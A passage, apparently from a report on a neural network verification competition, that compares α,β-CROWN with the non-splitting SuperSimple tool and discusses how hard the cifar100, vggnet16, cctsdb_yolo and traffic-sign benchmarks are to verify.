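The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the queries. Both cifar100 networks have eight residual blocks, and the larger is almost a standard ResNet-18. The designers removed every image that CROWN could verify without case splits and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest. The 40 queries that α,β-CROWN did not solve therefore come from a set that was already difficult.

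Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with the library that α,β-CROWN uses, but it never splits. In the regular track it solved 1,551 of 3,373 queries (46%), while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%). On cifar100 both tools found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs and SuperSimple found none. The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card.

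The largest network in the competition, vggnet16, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, but it was not the hardest to verify. α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 18 vggnet16 queries. Some of these queries let only one pixel change, which can leave most units stable, while others let every pixel change. The cctsdb_yolo queries are narrower still, letting only two inputs vary.

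The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but no tool proved any property of them. All 36 queries that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples. These networks combine max-pooling with sign functions. The loose relaxation of the sign function may be one reason for the lack of proofs, but some or all of the nine unsolved queries could have counterexamples that the tools missed.
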